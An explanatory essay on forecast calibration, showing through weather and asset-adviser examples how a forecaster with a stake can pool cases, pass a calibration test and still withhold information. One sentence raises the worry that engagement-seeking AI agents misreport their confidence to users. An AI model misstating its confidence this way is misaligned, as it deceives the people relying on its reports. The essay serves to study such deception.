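# How a forecaster with a stake in the decision can pass a calibration test and still mislead

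## What calibration is, and why a forecaster might want to mislead

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow or a 70% chance that one stock will do better than the rest. No single outcome can prove such a forecast wrong, because rain and dry weather are both compatible with 30%. A long series of forecasts provides more evidence, and the standard check on a series is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when, for each probability she announces, the event happens that often. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain.

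Statisticians developed much of the theory of calibration with weather forecasters in mind, but calibration matters wherever people read a number as a probability. On the evening of 5 November 2024, contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents on prediction markets. Each contract pays a dollar if the event happens. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of 353 million trades on the markets Kalshi and Polymarket, opens with that price. People can safely read the price as a 62% chance only if contracts at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time, which may be closer to true for some subjects and time horizons than for others.

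A calibrated forecaster is useful in practice because a listener can accept her predictions at face value, as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put it in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, asked whether the American public could do that with one of its main sources of weather news. They compared 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places with weather-station records. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspected the software that the channel's meteorologists used to adjust their forecasts, and nothing in the data suggests a motive to mislead, though some forecasters do have one.

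### When the forecaster has a stake

The sender is the person who announces the probability, and the receiver is the person who hears it and chooses what to do. The sender has a stake in the receiver's choice. Her honest forecast is the probability she believes, given everything she knows. Honesty depends on how her announcements relate to her beliefs, while calibration depends on how they relate to events, so a sender can have either one without the other.

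*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) introduces its analysis with the textbook case, a financial analyst who may shade her forecasts in favour of an asset because she earns a substantial commission when clients buy it. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) provides good evidence that such incentives exist. Cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical convertible bonds were on sale at the same time, and consumers often bought the expensive ones, which typically earned brokers twice the fee. These brokers were selling bonds, not issuing probabilities, so the results establish the motive but don't show what a broker would do with a forecast that clients could check.

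A forecaster can have a stake in the decision without earning a commission. A forecasting website, for example, may earn more from users who stay longer. In an example that Jain and Perchet work through, vague forecasts keep users on the site because the users still have something to find out. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, raise a similar worry about AI agents that seek engagement or revenue and report their own confidence to users who are deciding whether to give them a task.

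In Jain and Perchet's model, the receiver's only protection is the sender's track record. He knows neither the process that generates the events nor the strategy behind her forecasts, so he compares past announcements with past outcomes. While her record passes his calibration test, he takes her forecasts at face value and does whatever is best for him if they are right. When it fails, he stops following her. To discount her forecasts properly for her motives, he would need at least some prior view of how the events arise and how she turns her knowledge into announcements, and a receiver who had all that would need her much less. Many people who take advice are in a similar position, such as a client who has a file of old forecasts but no theory of the market.

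### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose half of all days have a 20% chance of rain and the other half an 80% chance, and the sender can tell each morning which kind of day it is. If she forecasts honestly over 1,000 days, she announces 20% on 500 days, and it rains on about 100 of them. She announces 80% on the other 500, and it rains on about 400 of them. Both forecasts match how often it rains, so she is calibrated.

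Now suppose she announces 50% every morning instead. Rain falls on about 500 of the 1,000 days, so she is exactly as well calibrated as before. A farmer deciding when to cut hay could have planned around the first set of forecasts, but he learns only how often it rains in the region from the second, and he may well have known that already.

In the second case, the sender gave the same forecast to cases for which her honest forecasts differ, which is called pooling. This is well known in the field. DeGroot and Fienberg described a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day as well-calibrated but "clearly useless", at least to anyone who knows that frequency. Such a forecaster lacks what they called refinement, which is how far the forecasts separate cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it is not.

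Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a starker version, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day (strictly, after any even number of days). They also mention a third, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. She is miscalibrated, since it always rains when she says 75%. Yet a receiver who looked through her record would soon learn to read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, and would then have as much information as the first forecaster could give him.

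A receiver can correct for forecasts that are wrong in a consistent way. A regular viewer of The Weather Channel, for example, could have learned to read "20%" as something like 5%. But if the sender gives two kinds of day the same number, the receiver can't tell them apart. A calibration test checks for consistent errors, which the receiver can often correct himself, but the pooled forecasts in the rain example pass it.

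An honest forecaster can also be calibrated without being accurate. Bickel and Kim note that rain becomes harder to predict further ahead, but that calibration need not get worse, because events given a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. A forecaster who knows little about next week can stay calibrated by keeping her forecasts near the average rate of rain. A person can even be better calibrated than someone else but less accurate. In an example from LessWrong's *Calibration* entry, someone who is 60% sure of each answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while someone who is 99% sure and right 90% of the time is overconfident but right far more often.

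### Honest forecasts are calibrated in the long run

A calibration test reveals little about how much of her information a forecaster is sharing. People use it mainly because an honest and well-informed forecaster can expect to pass. The classic result comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which considers a forecaster who each day announces a probability for an event on the next day, then learns what happened. She has a probability distribution over everything she might observe, and each forecast is the probability that follows from it given all she has seen so far.

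We then select a subset of days by any rule that uses only what she knew before each day's outcome. Among the days selected from the first k, let p be the proportion on which the event happened and π her average forecast. Dawid proved that if the rule keeps selecting days forever, p − π tends to zero with probability one. If the rule selects the days on which she announced something very close to 30%, the theorem implies that she is calibrated at 30%, and the same holds for any other number.

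This is because her surprises average out to zero, where a surprise is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) minus the forecast. When her probability is 80%, the surprise is +0.2 with probability 0.8 and −0.8 with probability 0.2, which gives an average of zero. The same holds for every forecast she makes, given all she knew when she made it. So no rule based on what she knew can pick out days on which the surprises tend to be positive or negative, and over many days their average approaches zero. The rule must be limited to what she knew because someone choosing days after seeing the weather could pick only the dry ones, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would then seem to overstate the chance of rain.

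There is a catch in the words "with probability one", because the probability in question is the forecaster's own. Strictly, Dawid showed that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must expect to be calibrated, which is some way from showing that she will be. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of dry weather on every even-numbered one. Her beliefs are perfectly consistent, and the weather would refute them within days. (Dawid himself thought it a serious problem for the theory of consistent belief that it obliges people to be so sure of their own calibration.)

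This problem disappears when the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones. The theorem's "probability one" is then the actual probability, as a receiver would want, and economists usually quote the theorem in this form. Pomatto concludes in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, that a forecaster who predicts according to the true law passes almost surely, so the tester runs no risk of rejecting a real expert and needs no theory of the subject. This holds only in the long run. After one period, an 80% forecast is at least 20 percentage points from the observed frequency, which can only be 0 or 100%.

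So honesty together with good information leads to calibration, but a calibrated forecaster need not be honest or well informed. The 50% forecaster's record matches the outcomes although she withholds everything she knows about particular days. Dawid made this point in his opening pages and also described an honest forecaster who could arrive at the same record. She believes that every trial is independent with the same unknown chance of success. After r successes in n trials, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is close to the success rate so far. With 500 successes in 1,000 trials, that is 501/1,002, or exactly 50%. Provided the success rate settles down, she will be calibrated, even if each success actually makes another one more likely. Dawid observed that the plain calibration check would not detect the pattern she has missed, though a check confined to trials that follow a success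 would. Foster and Hart cite a result that Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998, showing that even a forecaster with no knowledge can guarantee calibration.

Forecasters may be dishonest for different reasons. Dawid mentions forecasters who "cheat" by quoting numbers they do not believe, with the goal of making their calibration look better. A sender with a stake in the decision wants something else from the receiver, and needs a good record only to be listened to.

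### An adviser on commission

In a simple example, an asset pays either 1 or 0 each period. If it paid last period, it has an 80% chance of paying this period; if it did not, the chance is 20%. (Jain and Perchet use the same rule for rain.) Because the chance of switching is the same whether or not the asset paid last period, it pays in half of all periods in the long run.

The asset costs 0.60 a period. If the buyer believes it will pay with probability p, he expects to gain p − 0.60 from a purchase, so he buys when the forecast is at least 60%. We assume he buys at exactly 60%, where he expects to break even. The adviser knows this rule and can work out the true probability each period. She earns a commission of 1 for each purchase, whether or not the asset pays. The buyer does not pay the commission, and setting it to 1 simply makes her earnings equal the number of sales.

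The buyer does not know the rule. If he did, he could look at last period's result himself and would not need the adviser. In a case this simple he might eventually spot the pattern, so last period's result should stand for something he cannot easily see or interpret, such as the adviser's research.

With honest forecasts, the long-run averages come out like this:

| Last period | Share of periods | Honest forecast | Buyer's choice | Buyer's average gain | Adviser's commission |
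|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset paid | 1/2 | 80% | Buys | 0.20 | 1 |
| Asset did not pay | 1/2 | 20% | Does not buy | 0 | 0 |
| All periods | 1 | – | Buys half the time | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The buyer's gain of 0.10 per period with honest advice is the benchmark. Without advice, he would know at best that the asset pays half the time. Buying at 0.60 would then lose him 0.10 on average, so he would stay out and gain nothing. Honest advice is therefore worth the full 0.10 to him. An adviser who could foresee every payment would be worth twice as much, because the buyer would then gain 0.40 in the half of periods when the asset pays.

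The adviser has an incentive to mislead the buyer. In half of all periods, he is right to stay out because buying would lose him 0.40 on average, and she earns nothing. If he bought anyway, she would earn a commission of 1. A crude way to get him to buy is to announce 80% every time. He would buy every time for as long as he believed her, but the asset would pay after only half of those announcements. Anyone who kept a record would see the gap between 80% and 50%, and a calibration test is well suited to catching it.

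Suppose the buyer has kept the record for several thousand periods, and every number the adviser announced matches how often the asset went on to pay. He can rule out the crude lie of announcing chances that don't match the actual frequencies. But he can't tell from the record whether she knew the true chances and reported them honestly, or pooled some cases she could tell apart and announced their average chance for all of them. She is still on commission, which may give her a reason to pool them.

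## Running the calibration test and reading the result

To test a forecaster, a receiver needs a list of the probabilities she announced and a list of what happened. He groups her forecasts by announced probability, then finds how often the event happened in each group and how far that frequency is from the announced probability. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. She passes if the error is no larger than a tolerance he chose beforehand.

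In symbols, let T be the total number of forecasts, N(f) the number of times she announced the probability f, and r(f) the fraction of those times on which the event happened. Then:

calibration error = sum over every announced f of [N(f) / T] × |r(f) − f|

Because of the weights, a number she used twice counts for much less than one she used 500 times.

Collecting the two lists can take more care than the arithmetic. The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to record them every day. They also had to decide what counted as rain (at least a hundredth of an inch). For same-day forecasts, they ignored any rain that fell before they collected the forecast.

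### A ten-day example

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with ten days of weather. The chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and three forecasters announce the following:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
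| Coarse | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each forecaster uses two numbers, five times each, so the calibration error is the plain average of two gaps:

| Forecaster | Higher number | Rain on those days | Lower number | Rain on those days | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 4 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 0 |
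| Coarse | 60% | 3 of 5 | 40% | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Extreme | 100% | 4 of 5 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the honest and coarse forecasters pass and the extreme one fails. (Jain and Perchet's own formula gives 0.28 for the extreme forecasts, because it combines the gap for rain with the gap for no rain. The verdict is the same.)

The coarse forecaster's perfect score is partly luck. Of the five days she gave a 60% chance of rain, four had a true chance of 80% and one had a true chance of 20%, so the average was 68%. The true chance on her 40% days averaged 32%. If she kept mixing the days in these proportions, her error would settle at about 0.08, which still passes at a threshold of 0.1.

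### How long the record has to be

The honest forecaster was lucky too. Suppose she makes five forecasts of 80% and five of 20%, each the true probability, and the outcomes are independent. The observed frequencies have only a 17% chance of matching both forecasts exactly, and she has about a 60% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.1. So the receiver would reject her about four times in ten, even though she told him the true probability every day.

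The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so random gaps in different groups don't cancel out. They push the measured error above zero even for a perfect forecaster. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated cases, such as loan defaults, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Even those probabilities had a positive error on a stricter version of the test that also checks subgroups of cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows for a related measure that this bias becomes negligible when the number of groups is small relative to the number of forecasts.

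The size of the effect is easy to estimate. An honest forecaster who spreads her forecasts evenly over ten values, from 5% to 95%, will have an average error of about 0.10 after 100 forecasts, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 10,000. With a tolerance of 0.1, she would fail about half the time on the shortest of these records. A receiver can make the same estimate for any real record by simulation. He assumes that every forecast is exactly right, draws random outcomes with those probabilities, calculates the error, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the forecaster's actual error is typical of the simulated ones, he has no evidence against her. (Some error measures also give her a reason to misreport on a finite record, which is a separate problem.)

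A receiver may instead want to know how many forecasts it takes to detect a particular exaggeration, such as an adviser who says 60% when the true chance is 55%. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which is roughly how far an observed frequency tends to stray from the true probability by chance. For n independent forecasts of probability p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 60% is correct, the observed frequency will be within two standard errors of 60% about 95% of the time. For a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, one standard error must be 0.025:

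n = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.025² = 384

So he needs about 380 forecasts of 60% before an observed frequency of 55% looks suspicious. Even then he would catch the exaggeration only about half the time, because a true chance of 55% produces an observed frequency above 55% about as often as one below it. He needs about 780 to catch it four times in five. The number needed rises steeply as the gap narrows. By the two-standard-error rule, detecting a 10-point gap takes 96 forecasts and detecting a 1-point gap takes 9,600.

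These counts apply to each announced number separately, so a record of 1,000 forecasts spread over ten numbers is too short to detect most 5-point exaggerations at any one of them. They also assume independent outcomes. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) points out that rain forecasts are certainly not independent, and that allowing for this would widen the range of results an honest forecaster could produce. One storm that crosses 20 weather stations provides much less evidence than 20 separate storms.

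### Exact values or bins

Grouping by exact value works only if the forecaster repeats the same values. If she announces 61.3% one day, 58.9% the next, and never repeats a value, every group contains a single case. With forecasts around 60%, her average error would then be about 0.48 even if each one matched the true probability. In *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, Foster and Vohra (2011) avoid this by assuming that she chooses from a fixed list of values, and they note that many weather forecasters already round to the nearest tenth.

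When she doesn't round, the receiver can sort her forecasts into ranges, or bins, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests how well AI models forecast, uses ten bins.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 62% and 68% equally often, and that events given 62% happen 55% of the time while events given 68% happen 75% of the time. Both forecasts are 7 points off. But in a bin from 60% to 70%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the measured error is zero. Narrower bins would separate the two forecasts but leave fewer cases in each bin.

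Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, settles this trade-off with a rule to use the narrowest bins that still give the test a good chance of detecting an error of the size that matters. He works with forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, so his numbers don't carry over directly to yes-or-no events. In his setting, a record twice as long supports four times as many bins, and a receiver who wants to detect errors half as large with the same record must use a sixteenth as many.

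The receiver also has to decide which forecasts belong in the same test. *TWC Central*, a table of The Weather Channel's results for the central United States from 2008 to 2010, shows that rain followed 44% of all 60% forecasts, but 71% of those made six days ahead and only 34% of those made nine days ahead. A viewer who corrected every "60%" to 44% would have been 27 points too low at six days and 10 points too high at nine.

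A receiver should look at the gap between forecast and outcome at each forecast level, as well as the total calibration error. Suppose an adviser announces 90% in only 5% of cases, and the event happens in 10% of those cases. If her other forecasts are perfectly calibrated, her total error is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and she passes a test with a threshold of 0.1. Yet the 90% forecasts may well be the ones that lead people to act.

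### What the test catches

A receiver can catch consistent exaggeration without knowing how the forecaster produced her numbers. The property website Redfin labels some homes "hot", meaning they have at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of listing. Its algorithm uses more than 500 attributes of each home, and outsiders can't inspect it. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, followed 2,150 homes Redfin had labelled hot in Cook County, Illinois, over two weeks in March 2018. Only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time.

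If the true rate had been 70%, the standard error would have been about 1 percentage point, so the shortfall of 16.9 points is about 17 standard errors. Homes on sale in the same county in the same fortnight are not independent, because a slow market affects all of them. But even if the 2,150 homes provided only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, the shortfall would still be about two standard errors. We can't tell from this sample whether the label was equally unreliable elsewhere or in other months.

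Forecasters who exaggerate in public debate can fail a calibration test by even more. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

The evidence on weather services is more mixed. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of precipitation clearly failed. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 of them, and precipitation followed only 5.5%. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the frequency would almost certainly have been between 18.5% and 21.5%. Bickel and Kim suspected a software problem, but a commercial motive is also possible. *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), a blog post, quotes an article in which the statistician Nate Silver explains that viewers don't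 mind when a predicted shower fails to arrive but are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. A calibration test can't show which explanation is right, because the gap is the same either way.

Later data show less of a general bias towards rain. Bickel and colleagues examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's average day-ahead forecast was 3.2 percentage points too high in the cooler half of the year and only 0.6 points too high in the warmer half. Forecasts from CustomWeather, another commercial provider, were too low on average. But some of The Weather Channel's individual probabilities were still inaccurate. When it forecast a 70% chance of rain, for example, it rained 84% of the time. It also avoided forecasting 50% because it believed viewers would take that as an admission of ignorance, even though 50% was more than twice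 the average chance of rain and therefore informative.

A more recent British comparison is harder to interpret. The University of Reading's *Met Office vs BBC Weather* (2025) reported that the two apps predicted rain in 17% of hours, while it rained in just under 10%. The university's rain gauge may have missed very light rain. In *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, Rhodes gives later figures from the same study, in which the apps rated rain more likely than not in 17% of hours and it rained in 12%. If the researchers counted every hour with a forecast chance above 50% as a prediction of rain, the difference doesn't establish miscalibration. An app that announced 60% in 17% of hours and 2% in the rest would be perfectly calibrated if it rained in about 12% of hours. To test the apps properly, the researchers would have to group the hours by the percentage announced.

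### What a pass guarantees

Jain and Perchet prove that if a forecaster passes and her calibration error does shrink to zero as the record grows, a receiver who takes her forecasts at face value has no regret. This means that, in the long run, he could not have earned more by switching to any one other action in all the periods when she announced a given forecast, such as 60%.

This follows almost directly from calibration. If he takes the same action every time he hears 60%, his average payoff depends only on how often the event happens in those periods, which is 60% of the time. He chose the best action for a 60% chance, so no other fixed action could have done better. The argument works whatever he has at stake, so the receiver can rely on it even if the forecaster knows nothing about his circumstances. (A receiver could also ignore what the numbers mean and learn from results which action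 pays after each one, but that gives the sender different opportunities.)

On a finite record, the buyer who pays 0.60 for the asset can't have an average regret per period greater than the adviser's calibration error. If the observed frequency differs from the forecast by 0.05, the average value of a purchase differs from what he expected by the same amount. If the adviser's calibration error is 0.02, he could have gained at most another 0.02 per period by responding differently to her forecasts.

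The same buyer can still lose a good deal from forecasts that pass. The asset follows the same 80/20 rule as the weather, so the ten-day table can also serve as its record, with "Yes" meaning that it paid. As before, he buys at 60% or above:

| Forecasts | Result at a tolerance of 0.1 | Purchases | Payments received | Total cost | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pass | 5 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
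| Coarse | Pass | 5 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Extreme | Fail | 5 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With the coarse forecasts, he gains nothing but has no regret. If he had stayed out every time he heard 60%, he would also have gained nothing, and if he had bought every time he heard 40%, he would have lost 1.00. The extreme forecasts fail the test, yet they lead him to make the same purchases as the honest ones. (They would hurt a buyer who faced a price of 0.90. He would buy five times and lose 0.50, whereas an honest 80% would have kept him out.)

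The coarse forecasts cost him money on two days. On day 5 the honest forecast was 20%, but he heard 60%, bought the asset and lost 0.60. On day 10 the honest forecast was 80%, but he heard 40% and missed a gain of 0.40. These account for the whole difference of 1.00. Neither counts as regret, because regret compares his choices only with other fixed responses to the numbers he heard. He could have decided to buy, or not to buy, every time she said 60%, but he could not have decided to buy only on the 60% days when she privately believed 80%, because she gave him no way to identify those days.

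## Which dishonest forecasts would pass

A sender who can tell the 80% cases from the 20% cases can misreport them in many ways and still pass. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, as they are for the adviser's asset, and she announces only "60%" or "40%", neither of which she ever believes. In each 80% case she rolls a die, announcing "60%" on a roll of one to four and "40%" on a five or six. In each 20% case she does the reverse, so she announces "60%" a third of the time and "40%" two thirds of the time.

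Over 600 periods, with 300 cases of each kind, her record should look roughly like this:

| Announcement | 80% cases | 20% cases | Times the event happens | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 160 + 20 = 180 | 180/300 = 60% |
| 40% | 100 | 200 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 120/300 = 40% |

This sender mixes the cases in the right proportions, so her calibration error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, whereas the coarse forecaster in the ten-day example needed luck to get a perfect score.

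She could produce other forecasts in the same way. For any forecast f between 20% and 80%, the fraction of 80% cases in the group must be (f − 20)/60, with f in percentage points. A forecast of 70% needs five 80% cases for every 20% case, and a forecast of 50% needs equal numbers of each.

### Mean-preserving contractions

The 60/40 forecasts are a mean-preserving contraction of the honest ones. To make a contraction, we divide the periods into groups in any way we like, then replace each forecast with the average honest forecast in its group. The overall average doesn't change (it is 50% here), and the spread shrinks or stays the same.

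Jain and Perchet state the definition as a condition on a matrix. In the example, the matrix contains the sender's instructions for using the die:

| Honest forecast | Share of periods | Chance of announcing 60% | Chance of announcing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 20% | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In general, let w(p) be the share of periods with honest forecast p, and v(f) the share in which the sender announces f. The announced distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest one if we can find non-negative numbers g(p, f), the entries of the matrix, such that:

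- for each p, the sum of g(p, f) over all f is 1
- for each f, the sum of w(p) × g(p, f) over all p is v(f)
- for each f, the sum of w(p) × g(p, f) × p over all p is v(f) × f

The first condition requires her to always announce something. The second requires each announcement to occur as often as it should. The third is the most important because it requires the average honest forecast behind each announced number to equal that number. For "60%", the sum is (1/2 × 2/3 × 0.8) + (1/2 × 1/3 × 0.2) = 0.3, which equals 1/2 × 0.6, as required.

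DeGroot and Fienberg had used the same condition to compare two calibrated forecasters. One forecaster is at least as refined as the other if the first's announcements can be turned into the second's in this way. The least refined forecaster always announces the overall average, and the most refined always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

### The result and the reasons for it

If the events come from a stationary and ergodic process, a sender can produce a given long-run distribution of forecasts with a calibrated strategy if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest one (Jain and Perchet, Lemma 1). A strategy is calibrated here if its calibration error tends to zero in the long run.

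A process is stationary if the chance of any pattern of outcomes is the same whenever we start watching. For example, two wet days followed by a dry one must be as likely this year as fifty years from now. A process is ergodic if we can learn those chances from one sufficiently long record. The rain process with the 80/20 rule is both, provided the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry.

A process can be stationary without being ergodic. For example, a fair coin toss before the record begins might set the chance of rain at either 80% every day or 20% every day. Before the toss, the overall chance of rain on any day is 50%, but a sender who announced 50% every day would fail by 30 points because any one record contains only one kind of day.

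One half of the lemma says that every contraction passes. Each period the sender works out the honest forecast, finds its row in the matrix and draws an announcement with the chances given there. Among the periods in which she announces f, her honest forecasts average f in the long run. In those periods the event happens as often as her honest forecasts imply, because her surprises average to zero, as in Dawid's theorem. So the event happens with frequency f, and she passes.

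The other half is that nothing else passes. Her strategy can be anything that has a long-run distribution of forecasts, even if her announcements depend on last month's weather or her current record. For each honest forecast, we count how often she announced each number, and these shares form a matrix. Among the periods in which she announced f, the observed frequency again approaches the average of her honest forecasts. If she is calibrated, it also approaches f, so that average must equal f, which is the third condition. Using the past may change the order of her announcements, but she could have produced the same long-run distribution with the die.

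### What she cannot do

The sender can't shift the overall average forecast. Every honest forecast goes into some group, and the announcement for each group must equal the average of its honest forecasts, so if the honest forecasts average 50%, the announcements must too. An adviser who then says "60%" in half of all periods has to average 40% in the rest, so she can make some assets look better than they are only by making others look worse.

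She also can't go beyond her most extreme honest forecast without becoming miscalibrated. The true chance is always 80% or 20%, so when she says "85%", the event happens at most 80% of the time in the long run, which is at least 5 points less often than she forecast. If she does this in a tenth of all periods, it adds at least 0.005 to her long-run calibration error.

She can use "85%" occasionally if its share of her forecasts approaches zero over time. She might say it only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. She would then have used it on 1% of days after 10,000 days, and on 0.1% after a million. These forecasts could matter a great deal to the people who hear them, but they have no effect on the long-run distribution.

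A set of forecasts can respect both limits and still fail the test. Suppose the honest forecasts are 20%, 50% and 80%, each in a third of periods, and the sender wants to announce only 20% and 80%, each half the time. The average and the extremes are right, but she would have to announce 20% or 80% in the 50% cases, and there are no cases below 20% or above 80% to offset them.

DeGroot and Fienberg give a test that catches this for events that either happen or don't. A forecast's shortfall is how far it falls below a chosen threshold, or zero if it is above. The announced forecasts are a contraction of the honest ones only if their average shortfall is no larger at any threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the honest forecasts in this example have an average shortfall of 10 points (30 points in a third of periods), while the announced ones have 15 (30 points in half of them), so the announced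 forecasts are not a contraction.

### When the mix of cases keeps changing

A sender who pools needs a steady supply of the cases she wants to mix. In a stationary process, those cases keep arriving in the same long-run proportions. If the process isn't stationary, she may wait so long for the cases she needs that she fails the calibration test in the meantime.

Suppose the first 1,000 days each have an 80% chance of rain and the next 1,000 each have a 20% chance. Then come 2,000 days at 80%, 4,000 at 20%, and so on, with each new block as long as the whole record before it. If the sender announces 50% every day, her forecast is 30 percentage points below the observed frequency of rain after the first block and about right after the second. After that, the share of 80% days keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The observed frequency therefore swings between about 40% and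 60%, and her error does not converge to zero.

In this example, she can pool on only a vanishing share of days. During an 80% block, every "60%" she announces pushes the frequency for that number above 60%, and the block may make up half of her record by the time it ends. Yet judging by the contractions of the honest forecasts made so far, she would seem to have plenty of room to pool.

Part of the lemma's argument still holds for any process. If a forecaster uses a number often in a long record, the average of her honest forecasts on those occasions must be close to that number, or she fails the test. But she may not be able to achieve every distribution that meets this condition, because she has to keep passing along the way. Jain and Perchet's main result doesn't settle what she can achieve against non-stationary processes in general, and the problem remains open. It matters in practice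 because markets, climates and the information available to forecasters all change.

### What pooling costs the receiver

A receiver with the honest forecasts could produce the 60/40 ones himself by rolling the die, so the honest forecasts are worth at least as much to him, whatever he has to decide. He can't recover the honest forecasts from the 60/40 ones.

This is an example of an ordering of information that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source of information ranks above another if we can reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. Anyone who makes good use of the information then does at least as well, on average, with the higher-ranked source. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that, for calibrated forecasters, Blackwell's ordering is the same as their ordering by refinement. So the honest forecasts rank above every other set of forecasts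 that would let the sender pass in the long run.

How much a receiver loses depends on his decision. These are the average gains per period for buyers who face different prices for the asset:

| Price | Honest forecasts | 60/40 forecasts | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

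A buyer who can get the asset for 0.10 should always buy, and one who must pay 0.90 never should, so neither needs to know which kind of case he faces. Nobody does worse with the 60/40 forecasts than with a constant 50%, because every calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as one who always forecasts the average.

Blackwell's ordering can't rank every pair of forecasters. Suppose one forecaster says "20%" in a third of periods and "65%" in the rest, and another says "80%" in a third and "35%" in the rest. Both are contractions of the honest 20% and 80%, but neither is a contraction of the other. The first forecaster identifies some of the bad cases, and the second identifies some of the good ones. A buyer at 0.30 gains 0.23 per period from the first and 0.20 from the second. A buyer at 0.60 gains 0.03 from the first and 0.07 from the second. Which forecaster is more useful therefore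 depends on the buyer, though both buyers would prefer the honest forecasts.

### Is a pooled forecast a lie?

The sender's "60%" is true if it means that the event happens in 60% of the cases where she says it, but if it means that she believes today's event has a 60% chance, it is false every time.

Guo and Shmaya use the first meaning. In their model of a platform advising customers, messages from a calibrated sender "mean what they say". She is penalized if her numbers don't match the frequencies behind them, but not for being vague. They contrast this with earlier economic models that penalize lying, in which the sender has to name the true state and can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything she knows.

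The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* makes a more radical argument. In the standard model of signalling, a signal's meaning is just the change it makes to the receiver's beliefs, and that change depends on when people send it. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the other time. She may be lying a fifth of the time, or "dog" may mean an 80% chance of a dog and a 20% chance of a tree. By the same reasoning, "60%" could mean a two-to-one mixture of good and bad cases. This argument raises a real puzzle about signals that start with no meaning, but percentages already have one. A client who hears "60%" on Tuesday takes it to be about Tuesday's asset, and the adviser knows this.

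Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, builds such accepted meanings into his definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false. He is unsure how to treat probabilities. If a weather forecaster's information put the chance of rain at 95% and she reported 5%, he would want to call that a lie, but he notes that an outsider may struggle to establish what information she had. He solves this formally by treating the probability itself as the fact she is reporting. On that view, each of the 60/40 announcements is a lie.

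Some philosophers measure how far a statement departs from the speaker's belief. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, treats insincerity as a gap between the speaker's confidence and the confidence she expresses, and argues that overstating usually seems worse than understating by the same amount. *Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of lying as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. If we apply this idea to announced probabilities, the sender who says "60%" understates the chance by 20 points in two thirds of cases and overstates it by 40 points in the other third. The average size of the gap is about 27 points, but the sender still passes the calibration test, which requires only that the overstatements and understatements behind each announced number cancel out.

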